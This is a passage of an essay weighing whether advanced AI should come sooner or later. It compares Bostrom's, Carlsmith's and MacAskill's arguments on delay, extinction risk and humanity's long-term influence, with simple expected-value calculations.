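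In addition to claiming inevitability, Barnett and colleagues argue in a separate part of their essay that the benefits of automating all jobs will probably far exceed the costs. They mention medical cures that could greatly extend billions of lives, and perhaps an end to chronic pain. Their position is consistent, because they accept that people can delay AI but think an earlier date is better. Inevitability matters to their argument because it rules out never automating work. But the argument for hurrying depends on the claim that sooner is better, which someone equally convinced of inevitability could reject.

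Keller says AI worries him because he is a technological determinist. He argues that once governments no longer depend on their citizens' work, citizens would have to rely on their rulers' kindness or on what little power they had left. If he is right and AI is inevitable, people have a strong reason to protect themselves before it arrives.

### Is sooner better?

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins with an argument that seems to overwhelmingly favor speed. If people eventually settled the roughly 10 trillion stars in our supercluster of galaxies, with 10 billion people around each star, 10²³ people would be alive at a time. If each generation lasted a century, every second of delay would mean the loss of more than 10 trillion possible lives.

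But Bostrom concludes that people who want as many good lives as possible should put safety first. Galaxies last for billions of years, and one percent of a billion years is 10 million years, so cutting the risk of losing that future by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. On this view, a safety practice that cuts the risk by one point is worth vastly more than getting AI a few years sooner, and even a slight gain in safety justifies some delay.

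Bostrom makes an exception for people who care mainly about those already alive. If AI could greatly extend human life, a long delay would mean that many people died before they could benefit. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, explores this view with a simple model. He assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left, and that superintelligence could raise this to 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching it now and never launching it, and *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when:

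(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below about 97%. If superintelligence would extend life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit falls to 33%.

The model's results change greatly when people can wait for AI to become safer. The best delay is then usually no more than a few years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly. An earlier launch is better if safety improves very quickly, because people don't have to wait long, or very slowly, because they gain little by waiting. Bostrom's calculation leaves out future generations, whose interests were the main reason for his earlier conclusion.

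Carlsmith compares the gain from waiting with the dangers people face in the meantime. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, and he puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes at 0.1% a year. He calculates that even if safe superintelligence would eliminate both dangers, another year of delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point.

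The year of preparation in the example, worth 2 points, passes both tests. If it were worth only 0.5 points, it would still help humanity's chances of survival more than it hurt them, but people who cared only about those alive today might prefer not to wait. They could still support the safety practice, because it doesn't make anyone wait.

### Would the effects last?

A choice about AI could help people alive today but still make little difference to the long-run future. MacAskill doubts that people today are among the most influential who will ever live. Suppose a hundred trillion people are still to come. Before we look at any evidence, the chance that a given person is among the million most influential is one in 100 million. To raise that chance to one in ten, the evidence would have to be about 10 million times as likely if that person were among them as if they were not. He estimates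 that a statistically significant result in a typical clinical trial is only about three times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false, and the case for our special influence rests on informal arguments.

In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) replies that this assumes a huge future population, whereas people who call our time pivotal often do so because they think humanity may not survive. If there is a 10% chance that today's 7.7 billion people are the last generation, that alone makes the starting chance about one in 77,000. The evidence would then need to be only about 8,600 times as likely if the claim were true as if it were false, which is still a demanding standard. Measurements of AI progress in 2026 made an early arrival look more likely, but they provided little evidence about how well people can steer the result.

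A choice can also be worth making without being among the most influential in history. MacAskill answers that if a later time is more influential, altruists should invest their money and pass it on. At a 5% return, the money would grow about 17,000-fold in 200 years, but only about 10% in two years. Money saved until 2226 also cannot help anyone prepare for something that happens in 2028. If the arrival of AI is both fixed and close, preparation becomes more urgent.

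MacAskill's argument that we may know too little to improve the distant future is harder to dismiss. In 1600, well-educated Europeans believed that witches could summon storms, and they would have had little idea how to help people centuries later. People today may be just as wrong about which safety practices will help. A practice that is equally likely to do the same amount of good or harm has no value on average, even if its effects are large. This favors doing research and making rules that people can revise as they learn more.

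Rapid change also makes long-term plans less reliable. If a safety law lost 10% of its remaining influence each year as technology and politics changed, about 0.5% would be left after 50 years. But rapid progress makes it more likely that people will soon reach a technology that decides the long-run future. MacAskill considers this the best argument that the present is unusually influential.

Extinction doesn't fade in this way, so preventing it could have a lasting effect even if most laws don't. The value of preventing it depends on what happens afterward. If other dangers continue to carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, a civilization that survives AI can expect to last about 1,000 more years. Reducing the risk from AI by one percentage point would then be worth about 10 years of delay. Bostrom's figure of 10 million years requires later dangers to fall almost to zero. Even 10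 years is far longer than any delay that one company seems able to cause alone.
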